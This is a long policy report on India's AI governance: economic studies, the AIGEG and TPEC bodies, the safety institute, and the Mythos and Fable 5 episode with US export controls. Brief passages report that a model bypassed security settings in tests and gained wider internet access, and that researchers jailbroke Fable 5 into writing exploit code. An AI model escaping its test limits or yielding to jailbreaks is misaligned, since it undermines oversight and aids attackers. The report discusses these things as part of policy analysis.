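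The economists supported their caution with a statistical study of the United States, whose service industries they considered closest to the frontier of AI adoption. They examined monthly employment among non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025, allowing for wages, prices, interest rates and output. They looked for a change after December 2022, when generative AI came into wide use. After that date, employment in these industries responded less to growth in output, though it did not collapse. The rest of the private sector showed almost no such change.

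A date is a crude measure of a technology's effect, though, because many other things changed around the end of 2022. American technology companies, for example, were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The economists were careful to call their result a structural shift and not an effect of AI.

They were less careful with another source. To show that AI had done little harm so far, they cited *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, as finding only a minor difference in job prospects between occupations that AI affects heavily and those it doesn't. But the paper is better known for finding, from American payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most affected occupations had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers. This result mattered most to Indian readers because India's IT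 companies recruit graduates in very large numbers.

The chapter also discusses catastrophic misuse more frankly than MeitY's guidelines do. The economists warned that AI combined with cheap gene-editing kits could "in principle" let someone without formal training engineer a pathogen. They wanted India's AI safety institute to test models for such dangers, publish the results, and work with its British counterpart. Elsewhere in the Economic Survey, they put the likelihood of a financial shock originating in AI and worse than the 2008 crisis at 10–20%, according to Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India's IT job engine* (2026). Such a shock would not be an existential catastrophe, but the estimate is strikingly high for a government document to give for any danger from AI.

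### What people have measured

India has the most at stake in software, and the best Indian figures also concern software. According to NITI Aayog's roadmap, BCG looked at more than 35 pilot projects with clients and found that AI improved productivity across the whole software development process by 10–20%. The gains were 15–25% in writing code, documentation and testing, but only 0–10% in working out what the client wants and in deploying the finished product. For simple applications, such as a dashboard, the overall gain could reach 50–60%.

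These numbers show how a large gain in one task becomes a modest one for the whole job. But they are a consultancy's observations of its own clients' pilots, and companies tend to choose promising projects for pilots. The roadmap does not describe a comparison group. The figures also date from 2025 or earlier, and coding tools have improved a great deal since then.

The strongest evidence on call centres comes from a study that NITI Aayog mentions only as "research at Stanford". This appears to be *Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published in 2025. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems each agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed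 and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

According to NITI Aayog, the study also found that the tool caused no job losses. But comparing agents within a company can't show how many agents it will hire once they all have the assistant. NITI Aayog's other example, the Swedish payments company Klarna, is more reassuring for Indian call centres. Klarna relied on chatbots alone, found that quality suffered, and began hiring people again.

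There are many examples of AI use in Indian farming, health and schools, but few measurements of its effects. The Economic Survey describes AI-enabled networks that have improved prices and logistics for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states, but gives no figure for how much more the farmers earned. Health workers are using portable devices to screen for oral cancer in eastern India and thermal imaging to screen for breast cancer in the south. The chapter gives no results for either. A school pilot in Pimpri-Chinchwad, near Pune, reportedly made students more engaged and teachers more focused, but it covered only 18 classrooms in three schools.

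One of the more concrete results comes from public administration. Assam introduced an AI-based attendance app in its schools and used it to remove 400,000 "ghost students" who existed only on paper, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The state no longer has to supply meals, uniforms and textbooks for them. Krishnan has this sort of gain in mind when he talks about governments being short of money. But removing these names is a one-off gain, and part of the credit belongs to the people who decided to check attendance.

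Far more companies seem to have adopted AI than have seen results from it. The finance ministry's economists cited a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 organisations around the world, in which 88% said they used AI in at least one part of the business. Of those, only 7% had fully deployed it. Only about 39% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, though profit is an imperfect test because competition may lead companies to pass real gains on to customers as lower prices.

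### A worked example

A simple formula connects results like these with the forecasts for the whole economy. The gain equals the share of output that comes from tasks AI can help with, times the adoption rate, times the cost saving on each task. The numbers below illustrate the formula and are not estimates for India.

Suppose a quarter of India's output comes from tasks that AI can help with, and AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 20%. If everyone used it, the gain would be 0.25 × 1 × 0.20, or 5% of output. The table shows the gain at lower rates of adoption, using the 2024 GDP of $3.6 trillion.

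| Adoption | Gain in output | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | $180 billion |
| 50% | 2.5% | $90 billion |
| 10% | 0.5% | $18 billion |
| 5% | 0.25% | $9 billion |

Adoption here means the share of the affected work that people do with AI. McKinsey's figure for full deployment, about 6% of all the organisations surveyed, is probably closer to that share than its 88% figure, which counts a bank as a user if one department has a chatbot. Adoption in India's small workshops and shops must be well below 6%. The gains also occur only once, so if India took five years to go from no adoption to 10%, growth would be about a tenth of a percentage point a year higher during that time.

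NITI Aayog's $500–600 billion is 7.6–9.1% of the GDP it expects in 2035 without the additional AI. If AI affected a quarter of output and was used for half of that work, the cost saving would have to be 61–73% to produce this gain. This doesn't refute the projection, because NITI Aayog also counts robots and older kinds of machine learning, which would bring in many more tasks, but it does show how much the projection depends on wide adoption. An Indian presentation to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, also depends on wide adoption. It projected a productivity gain of up to 5.4% by 2030, slightly above the top row of the table.

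The formula doesn't count new products, and it values a cancer screening by its cost rather than by the life it may save. The second omission could be large for Krishnan's clinics. If the main benefit of AI is better health care for people who had almost none, GDP is a poor measure of it.

### Informal workers

Better AI models won't remove some of the causes of low adoption in India. The roughly 400 million people in the informal sector work without formal contracts, often alone or in tiny firms, and NITI Aayog acknowledges that they have little access to formal training. A street vendor, for example, has no IT staff to install an application and no employer to pay for a course.

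A white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, covers some of these obstacles. Deshmukh (2026) summarises it in Japanese in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*. Large companies can afford to adapt an advanced model to their own systems, while small ones depend on narrow or subsidised tools. AI also tends to do worse in Indian languages when a conversation is subtle or the speaker switches between languages, as many Indians do in everyday speech.

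The government's partial answer is Bhashini, MeitY's project for translating speech between Indian languages. A voice service that works on a cheap phone would reach many people whom an English text chatbot would not. But it would have to work very well before farmers trusted it with a season's income.

### IT exports

The IT industry matters far more to India than its small share of jobs suggests, because it exports so much. The parliamentary committee says India ranked first in the world for exports of information and communication services in the 2024 Network Readiness Index. The industry grew by doing work for foreign clients at lower wages than they would pay at home.

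AI can make Indian engineers more productive and still leave the industry poorer. Suppose an American insurer pays an Indian company for 100 engineers, and AI raises each engineer's output by 20%. About 83 engineers can then do the same work. If the insurer pays by the head, the Indian company loses about 17% of its revenue from the contract unless it finds other paid work for the remaining engineers. If the contract has a fixed price, the company keeps the saving until renewal, when a rival with the same tools will offer to do the work for less. In either case, much of the gain goes to the insurer and shows up in American productivity.

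The insurer may also decide that it no longer needs an Indian company. The finance ministry's economists feared that if the industry adapted too slowly, AI would end up "hollowing out" its core value. NITI Aayog points out that AI could also bring work to India, for example by translating calls in real time or softening accents, which would let centres there serve customers who now insist on someone local. It is hard to know which effect will be larger, since a voice system that can translate a customer's complaint may soon be able to deal with it too.

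### Foreign models and chips

Indian companies that build on foreign models have to pay for them. If AI saves a hospital 20 rupees of every 100 it spends and the model's American owner charges 5, 15 stay in India. That is still a good bargain, but the owner can raise the price or withdraw the model. Indian officials later spent part of the summer seeking assurances about access to American models.

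India could not easily replace them either. The finance ministry's economists simulated ten years of data-centre building, in which operators needed finance, electricity and advanced chips. Finance limited the operators at first, but the shortage of chips then limited them for most of the period, and cheaper credit only made them reach that shortage sooner. The economists concluded that India should favour small models for particular purposes, which can run on ordinary computers and phones. Krishnan took the same view in The Hindu. Small models seem sensible for a crop-advice service, but they may not be enough for software companies whose foreign rivals have the strongest models available.

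### Who receives the gains

Sen expected AI to raise the incomes of experienced people who can direct it, and to push many younger and less skilled workers into insecure gig work. He accepted that growth would eventually create new jobs, but warned in The India Forum that such transformations "can take decades". His remedies included shorter working weeks and loans to help employees buy shares in their companies. In NITI Aayog's adoption model, displaced workers move straight into other work in the same sector, so there is no such delay.

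The Madras white paper also found the danger greatest for people at the start of their careers, according to Deshmukh. Juniors acquire the judgement that senior posts require by doing dull jobs such as resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing routine code. Companies could have their recruits supervise AI and correct its mistakes, or they could hire fewer recruits, and the white paper left open which they would choose. AI is creating some new roles, such as specialists who take over the cases a machine can't handle, but Indian surveys do not track whether these are steady jobs or piecework.

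## April 2026: the AI Governance and Economic Group

In April 2026 MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), with Krishnan as convenor, to coordinate policy on AI's risks and plan for the job losses that the finance ministry's economists feared. The economists had written in the Economic Survey that they wanted their AI Economic Council to be "separate from the Governance Council" that MeitY was planning, but MeitY merged the two into AIGEG.

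### The plan of November 2025

The governance half of the group comes from the November 2025 guidelines, in which MeitY's drafting committee proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries, regulators and advisers to set policy for the whole government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would brief the group on new AI capabilities, gaps in the law and developments abroad. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced in January 2025, would test AI systems and send its risk assessments to both bodies.

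The committee called the group a "decision-making body", but it left enforcement to regulators that already had legal powers. The Reserve Bank of India, for instance, would deal with AI in finance, while MeitY would oversee AI regulation overall. In December the Press Information Bureau (2025) confirmed that regulators would keep this role "within their legal mandate". It also claimed that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", but the guidelines are voluntary and can't prevent deployment.

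There is a good case for leaving enforcement with existing regulators, because the Reserve Bank understands banks and a new AI regulator would need years to learn as much. But the same general-purpose model may answer questions from a bank's customers, summarise a hospital's records and write code for a power company. A flaw in it would be a problem for three regulators, none of which supervises the developer.

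### AIGEG's members

The founding order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), is a short office memorandum dated 13 April. It names ten members, who differ a good deal from those the drafting committee had suggested.

| | Proposed in November 2025 | Appointed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister, with the junior IT minister as vice chair |
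| Ministries and departments | IT, telecommunications, science and technology, home affairs, external affairs | Secretaries of IT (Krishnan, as member convenor), telecommunications, science and technology, economic affairs |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection, with others such as the Reserve Bank | None |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | Chief executive of NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser |
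| National security | No separate seat | National Security Council Secretariat |

Having a minister as chair gives AIGEG more influence, because Vaishnaw, unlike a scientific adviser, can take a proposal to the cabinet himself. But he also runs the ministry that promotes Indian AI, so the group is less likely to tell that ministry to slow down.

The regulators' absence probably matters more. The drafting committee wanted them to help make the policy because they can penalise a bank or a telecoms company, but AIGEG has to coordinate them without having them as members. MeitY also gave no seat to the ministries for labour, education or skills, although it expects AIGEG to plan for lost jobs. Presumably the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office writes the Economic Survey, will have to raise workers' interests.

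### Governance and jobs

AIGEG has nine terms of reference, and MeitY took six of them almost word for word from the guidelines. The group must coordinate policy across government, develop India's strategy on AI governance, oversee national initiatives, promote beneficial uses of AI, and study emerging risks and gaps in the law. It must also issue guidelines to hold companies accountable for breaches of Indian law.

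The other three are the tasks the economists had proposed for their AI Economic Council: drawing up the ten-year roadmap of affected jobs, assessing job losses in advance, and sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The assessments must come with plans to help people through the change.

Having the same people handle both tasks has some merit, because restricting a model may reduce output and jobs, and speeding up adoption may add to the risks.

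However, MeitY adopted the economists' tasks without their firmest safeguards. The order leaves out their proposals to make every major deployment show a credible path to net social and economic benefit, and to strictly limit surveillance, the monitoring of workers and opaque decisions. It also leaves out their proposal that companies register AI products so that the government could track how fast AI was spreading. Without a register, it is hard to see how AIGEG would learn what companies were deploying, let alone assess the effects beforehand.

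Suppose AIGEG decides that replacing call-centre staff with AI agents belongs under "defer". A government department could then delay the contract for its own helpline, but a private company in Gurugram could carry on as before because nothing in the order obliges it to wait. The label would affect little beyond public spending unless a regulator chose to act on it.

### AIGEG's legal powers

An office memorandum is an instruction within the government. MeitY issued this one with Vaishnaw's approval and cited no Act of Parliament, so AIGEG cannot fine a company, demand its documents or order it to withdraw a product. By contrast, MeitY calls the Data Protection Board of India, which enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a "statutory enforcement body". The memorandum provides no budget, staff or meeting schedule. The drafting committee wanted a permanent group, but a future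 minister could replace this one with another memorandum.

Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* carries the ministry's announcement, in which officials called AIGEG India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. The description is fair if the emphasis is on policy. AIGEG's influence comes from its members' ability to carry out what they agree on through their own departments. MeitY can amend the IT Rules, and the economic affairs department prepares the national budget.

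### TPEC

MeitY's order setting up the expert committee, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), has the same date. Krishnan chairs the committee. The other members are Ravindran, who led the drafting of the guidelines; Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar; and representatives of three industry bodies. Nasscom represents software and services companies, the Data Security Council of India works on privacy and cybersecurity, and MAIT represents hardware makers.

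The ministry described the committee's members as "a carefully selected group of experts" from research, industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). But industry holds half of the six seats. The industry representatives will know what a rule would cost, though their own members would have to pay it. The drafting committee had also wanted specialists in law, national security and law enforcement, but MeitY reserved no seats for them.

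TPEC can only advise. Its terms of reference cover AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps and diplomacy, but not the labour market, so AIGEG has no expert committee to help with the economic half of its work.

Tech Observer, a technology news site, predicted that TPEC's work would shape how India regulates AI and what companies have to do to comply. If it does, that will be largely because of Krishnan, who chairs TPEC, convenes the group it advises, and runs the ministry that would draft any resulting rule. This should save time, but it also gives one official several chances to suppress advice he dislikes.

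It also means Krishnan is well placed to put existential risk on the agenda, if he is as concerned about it as the September headline suggests. Ravindran, who has called the term overused, might not give him much encouragement.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for AI computing, data, models and training. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a "hub and spoke" model in which universities and companies join the institute and take on projects. That sounds more like a research network than a laboratory with its own testers. Nine months later, the drafting committee was still asking for "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat, which suggests that the institute had neither.

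No staff number, separate budget or published evaluation of a frontier model has been found for the institute, nor has any agreement giving it access to a model before release. This is weak evidence that the institute has not tested models, because it may have done so in confidence. But in March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development.

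The parent mission has also spent much less than planned. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bengaluru, the government allocated about ₹10,300 crore (₹103 billion) to the mission over five years. Actual spending in 2024–25 was ₹19 crore. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore during the year, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore in full, it will have used less than a fifth of the allocation over the three years. It is unclear how much of the money goes to the safety institute.

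### A hypothetical case: a model that can hack

Suppose an American company announces a frontier model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that Indian banks use, and plans to start selling it in a month. Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised a similar problem in April 2026.

The safety institute is the obvious body to test the model, but it has no legal right to early access. It could ask the company for early access, or wait for the release and pay, but by then criminals could buy access too. TPEC could brief AIGEG on what the model can do, and the Data Security Council's representative might know which companies were most exposed.

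AIGEG could then settle the government's position. Its members might ask the company to let Indian banks use the model first to find their own flaws, press departments to repair their systems, or recommend a new law. The National Security Council Secretariat's representative could bring in the security agencies. All of this could happen within days if Vaishnaw called the members together, and it would be better than ministries writing to the company separately.

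Any binding order would have to come from another body. The Reserve Bank can order banks to fix their systems, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India can do the same for stock exchanges and brokers. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, can demand information from companies and give them directions under Section 70B of the IT Act. These powers are most useful for protecting the likely victims. CERT-In could try to use its powers against the developer, but would struggle to enforce them against a company whose staff and computers are in California.

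The government's strongest legal power is probably Section 69A of the IT Act, which lets it block an online service on grounds such as national security. It used that section to ban TikTok in 2020. But a block would also shut out Indian banks that wanted to use the model for defence, and it would not stop a hacker in another country from using it. The IT Rules would not help much either, because they mainly cover unlawful content on platforms, not a model's ability to hack.

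So India could protect some of its own systems and perhaps keep the model off its market. But none of these bodies could realistically make the company take the steps that matter most to anyone worried about existential risk: delay the release worldwide, test the model for other dangers, or stop training a more capable successor.

### AIGEG since April

Unnamed senior officials gave the most detailed account of AIGEG's plans about two weeks after MeitY created it. According to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, they expected it to push for a single legal framework for all companies offering AI in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official said that rules already existed for internet companies but that AI "presents a different set of challenges". Two months later, Krishnan said publicly that the time had probably come for separate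 legislation, so some officials had evidently reached that view before he did, or at least before he was willing to say so.

The officials also expected AIGEG to steer most of the funding towards a few uses of AI in health care, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months of April 2026, between April and October 2027. Such results would be welcome because there are few measurements of AI's effects in Indian clinics, farms and schools. The officials planned consultations on which jobs AI would affect and wanted to make retraining a priority.

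No AIGEG meeting has been publicly reported so far, and there is no sign of a roadmap, a list of uses to defer or guidelines for companies. The group may well have met, since committees of officials often meet without publicity.

But MeitY, not AIGEG, has been the one speaking publicly about the work on an AI law. Krishnan's July remarks in The Pioneer on drafting a law were about what the ministry could do. In December the ministry also explained why the consultation paper was late, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported. The distinction may matter little to Vaishnaw, who heads both, but it would matter more to the other departments, because AIGEG was supposed to give them a say.

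### The "AI Governance Groups" of September

The lack of news about AIGEG makes it harder to interpret the line in Business Today that the government was "considering building a AI Governance Groups". Krishnan had been AIGEG's convenor for five months, so he is very unlikely to have forgotten it.

The most likely explanation is still a garbled reference to AIGEG. The drafting committee called the body the "AI Governance Group", and MeitY still used that name in TPEC's founding order on the day it created AIGEG. Krishnan may well have used it too. The stray "a" before a plural also suggests somebody added an "s" to the name of a single body. If this is right, Krishnan probably described what AIGEG was going to do, and the reporter mistook this for a proposal.

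Krishnan may instead have had additional groups in mind, perhaps one for frontier models or one for each sector. The plural and the word "considering" fit this reading better, and AIGEG's lack of regulators would be a good reason to want more groups. But no other report mentions such a plan. According to Prokerala, he said in July that India needed "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", which calls for rules more than committees.

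It is also possible that AIGEG existed only on paper and that Krishnan was talking about getting it to work. The lack of any reported meeting is consistent with this, though "considering" would be a strange word for a body his minister had already approved. The groups could also have been international, since Business Today tagged the story with Pax Silica, but a tag is very weak evidence. The phrase is therefore not proof that India was planning new institutions.

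## April to August 2026: restricted frontier models and the turn towards a dedicated law

Six days before MeitY created AIGEG, Anthropic announced an AI model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Over the next four months, that model and its successors led Indian officials to worry that somebody might use a powerful model to attack India's banks, and that the US government might stop Indians from using such models at all. During this period, the ministry also went from avoiding an AI law to preparing one.

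### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

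The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement, which is good evidence that the flaws were real, even though a company has a commercial interest in making its product sound powerful.

The same ability serves attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic gave the model to large companies such as Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own software before criminals had anything comparable. No Indian company was part of the programme at first, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. *The Making of a Mythos* (2026), published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, criticised this "asymmetry in access". An Indian bank that ran much of the same software as JPMorganChase could not use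 Mythos to search its own code, as JPMorganChase could.

By 17 April, the Indian payment companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic for early access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

### How India responded

On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and Vaishnaw met the banks. Sitharaman described the threat as unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She told the banks to hire the best security specialists available and report suspicious activity immediately, and asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response. AIGEG, then ten days old, does not appear in this official account. The government also set up a panel led by the chairman of the State Bank of India to assess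 the threat, according to The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026).

India has a lot to lose because so much of daily life has moved online so quickly. Almost everyone uses the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) to send money between bank accounts by phone, so a flaw in shared banking software could affect hundreds of millions of people. The Week also reported that Mythos had bypassed security settings in tests before its release and gained broader access to the internet. This behaviour relates more to the fear of losing control of an AI system than to the fear of hackers, the only threat Sitharaman's instructions dealt with.

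Krishnan reportedly told a conference in Chennai on 28 April that AI-enabled cyberattacks were a "very real threat" and that the government was talking to Anthropic about them. The quotation is second-hand, taken from *Govt in Talks with Anthropic Over AI Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), in which the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep summarises a report in The Hindu. If it is accurate, he was already calling an AI risk "real" nearly five months before the Business Today headline, though he was referring to cyberattacks.

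On 26 April CERT-In issued a high-severity warning that frontier models could find flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The Reserve Bank wrote to the banks the next day and to payment companies on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) reports that it told them to assume that attackers will get in and to build systems that stop a break-in from spreading. It also told them to fix serious flaws faster, keep a list of their software components and rehearse for AI-assisted attacks.

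The Reserve Bank advised banks to treat any of their own AI agents that can reach their systems as a privileged user, give it no more access than its task requires, make it wait for approval at set points, and log everything it does. These measures would limit the damage if an outsider hijacked the agent or it did something nobody asked for. The advice is probably the closest any Indian regulator came in these months to a precaution against losing control of AI, although it applies only inside banks and payment companies.

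The insurance regulator also gave insurers until 22 May to report on their defences, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* (2026). On 25 May CERT-In published a guide, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), which covers suppliers and staff training as well as technical defences. In June the Reserve Bank told banks to have their boards approve an assessment of their weaknesses and a dated plan for fixing them by the end of the month, Outlook Business reported.

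On 24 June the Reserve Bank also proposed rules that would require banks to keep an inventory of their AI models and adopt a board-approved policy on the risks, according to Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026). The draft covers models that banks obtain from other companies. A Reserve Bank survey of financial institutions identified AI-enabled attacks as the most important near-term challenge, but also found sound practice in testing critical systems (Outlook Business).

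None of this needed a new Act, which somewhat weakens the case for one. The Reserve Bank could write to the banks within four days of the ministers' meeting because it already supervised them. CERT-In's advisories are not formally rules, but Khaitan & Co (2026), a law firm, warned that they work as "de facto compliance benchmarks", because the agency has in the past required organisations to show that they followed them. A company may therefore get into trouble for ignoring one. All these measures applied to the possible victims of an attack rather than to the developer of the model.

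### India's search for access

The government also wanted Mythos for India's own defence. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reported that by 29 April it was discussing access with Washington and Anthropic. Unnamed officials said in May that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were among the companies testing their software against Mythos in a secure environment, according to *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Infosys was particularly keen to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software.

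On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 additional partners. Unnamed sources in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos* said that fewer than ten were Indian organisations, some of them government agencies. The sources did not name the organisations, and The Free Press Journal reported three days later that details of the participants were still to come. Most Indian banks still had no access to Mythos.

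### What the United States restricted in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept working. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026),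 the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, the order denied hackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it publicly named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

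| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for approved users, with wider foreign access still under discussion |

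The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). To get them lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department could reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request, so a country could not avoid such restrictions just by changing supplier.

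According to Anthropic, the controls on both models ended on 30 June, but it was still working with the US government on extending Mythos 5 to foreign partners. Some Indian coverage suggests that the controls on Mythos 5 continued. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, wrote in early July that Washington had retained them. Whether the controls had formally ended made little practical difference to an Indian bank that wanted the model.

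### Krishnan in Washington

Krishnan led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both still off. The group aims to build AI supply chains that do not run through China, but India was more immediately concerned about losing access to American models. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs", Krishnan said, if India was to rely on those models for technology, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

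Suppose a state health department uses a foreign model to help read X-rays in rural clinics, and the model becomes unavailable on a Friday night, as Fable 5 did. The department might have another model running by Monday, but someone would have to check that it read the X-rays as accurately, and until then patients would have to wait for a doctor. Similarly, experts told Gupta that a company that changes models has to repeat its performance tests and certification, so it may not return to the original supplier even after access is restored.

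Krishnan said he had received an assurance. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying there was an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He told ANI that the Americans would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

Both promises are limited. The first covers only technology that India already has, so Washington could honour it and still refuse to supply the next model. The second depends on who counts as a trusted partner, which Krishnan did not explain. He also hedged, saying "I think that was an assurance".

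The American account was even more guarded. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, spoke of "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026). He said the talks were too sensitive to discuss in public. No written agreement has surfaced, and within a week Lutnick left open the option of new restrictions. The result was respectable for a short visit, but too uncertain for an Indian hospital to plan around.

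Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not accept access at Washington's discretion and should ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least for published criteria. That seems right, because an Indian company could use published criteria to judge in advance whether it was likely to lose access to a model.

### From a possible law to a draft

Vaishnaw had raised the idea of an AI law before any of this happened. On 11 June he told the Press Trust of India that "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that he said India needs a new law, while The Pioneer reports that he said only that it may need one.

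The American order cannot have been Vaishnaw's reason, because it reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, when it was already the early morning of 13 June in India. Unnamed officials had also told Aryan in late April that they expected a single legal framework for AI companies.

On 3 July, at a cybersecurity event in Delhi, Krishnan said that the time had probably come for separate legislation. Kumar (2026) gives more of Krishnan's reasoning in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. The ministry had dealt with its early concerns, such as deepfakes and effects on labour, through new rules under existing laws. But now, he said, "we may need to think more deeply and make additional regulations". He did not name Mythos or the American order in these remarks on legislation.

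That day he also discussed Chinese apps that people had misused to disable battery-powered rickshaws remotely. The government asked Google and Apple to remove three of the apps from their stores. Such a request has a good chance of working because both companies have large businesses in India.

VPN providers, which route a user's internet traffic through servers elsewhere, are a harder case. India has a registration system for them, but many serve Indian customers from abroad without registering. A foreign AI company could try the same. The effectiveness of a new law would therefore depend on the company having something to lose in India. Anthropic probably does, since India is its second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates in Gupta's report.

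On 9 July Krishnan went further and said that the government would begin consulting interested groups and drafting the regulation. In the following month's column, Nadkarni called the move towards a law the most consequential development of the period, but noted that the law's form, scope and relationship with existing Acts were all undecided. Krishnan also said that ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI since the February summit.

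Soon afterwards, Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, asked in Parliament whether chatbots count as intermediaries under the IT Act, which would give their makers some protection from liability. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depended on the service, what the AI system did in it, and the relevant provisions. A law could usefully settle the question, because this answer, though accurate, is not much use to a company trying to work out its liability or to someone who wants to sue it.

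By 19 July Krishnan was citing the United States as a precedent. "Today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", he said in the interview that Prokerala carried. The US government had restricted foreigners' access to two models on national security grounds, but the country had not passed a general law on AI companies' duties to the public. A June executive order asked developers to voluntarily offer the government new models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

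India could not copy the export order either, because it has no frontier model to withhold. But the precedent probably helped Krishnan at home, because opponents of an AI law could no longer cite the United States as a government that left its leading AI companies alone. He also said that India had exchanged views on regulation with the European Union and the Pax Silica countries, and that designing a law that could keep up with the technology would "take some time".

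### Strategic autonomy

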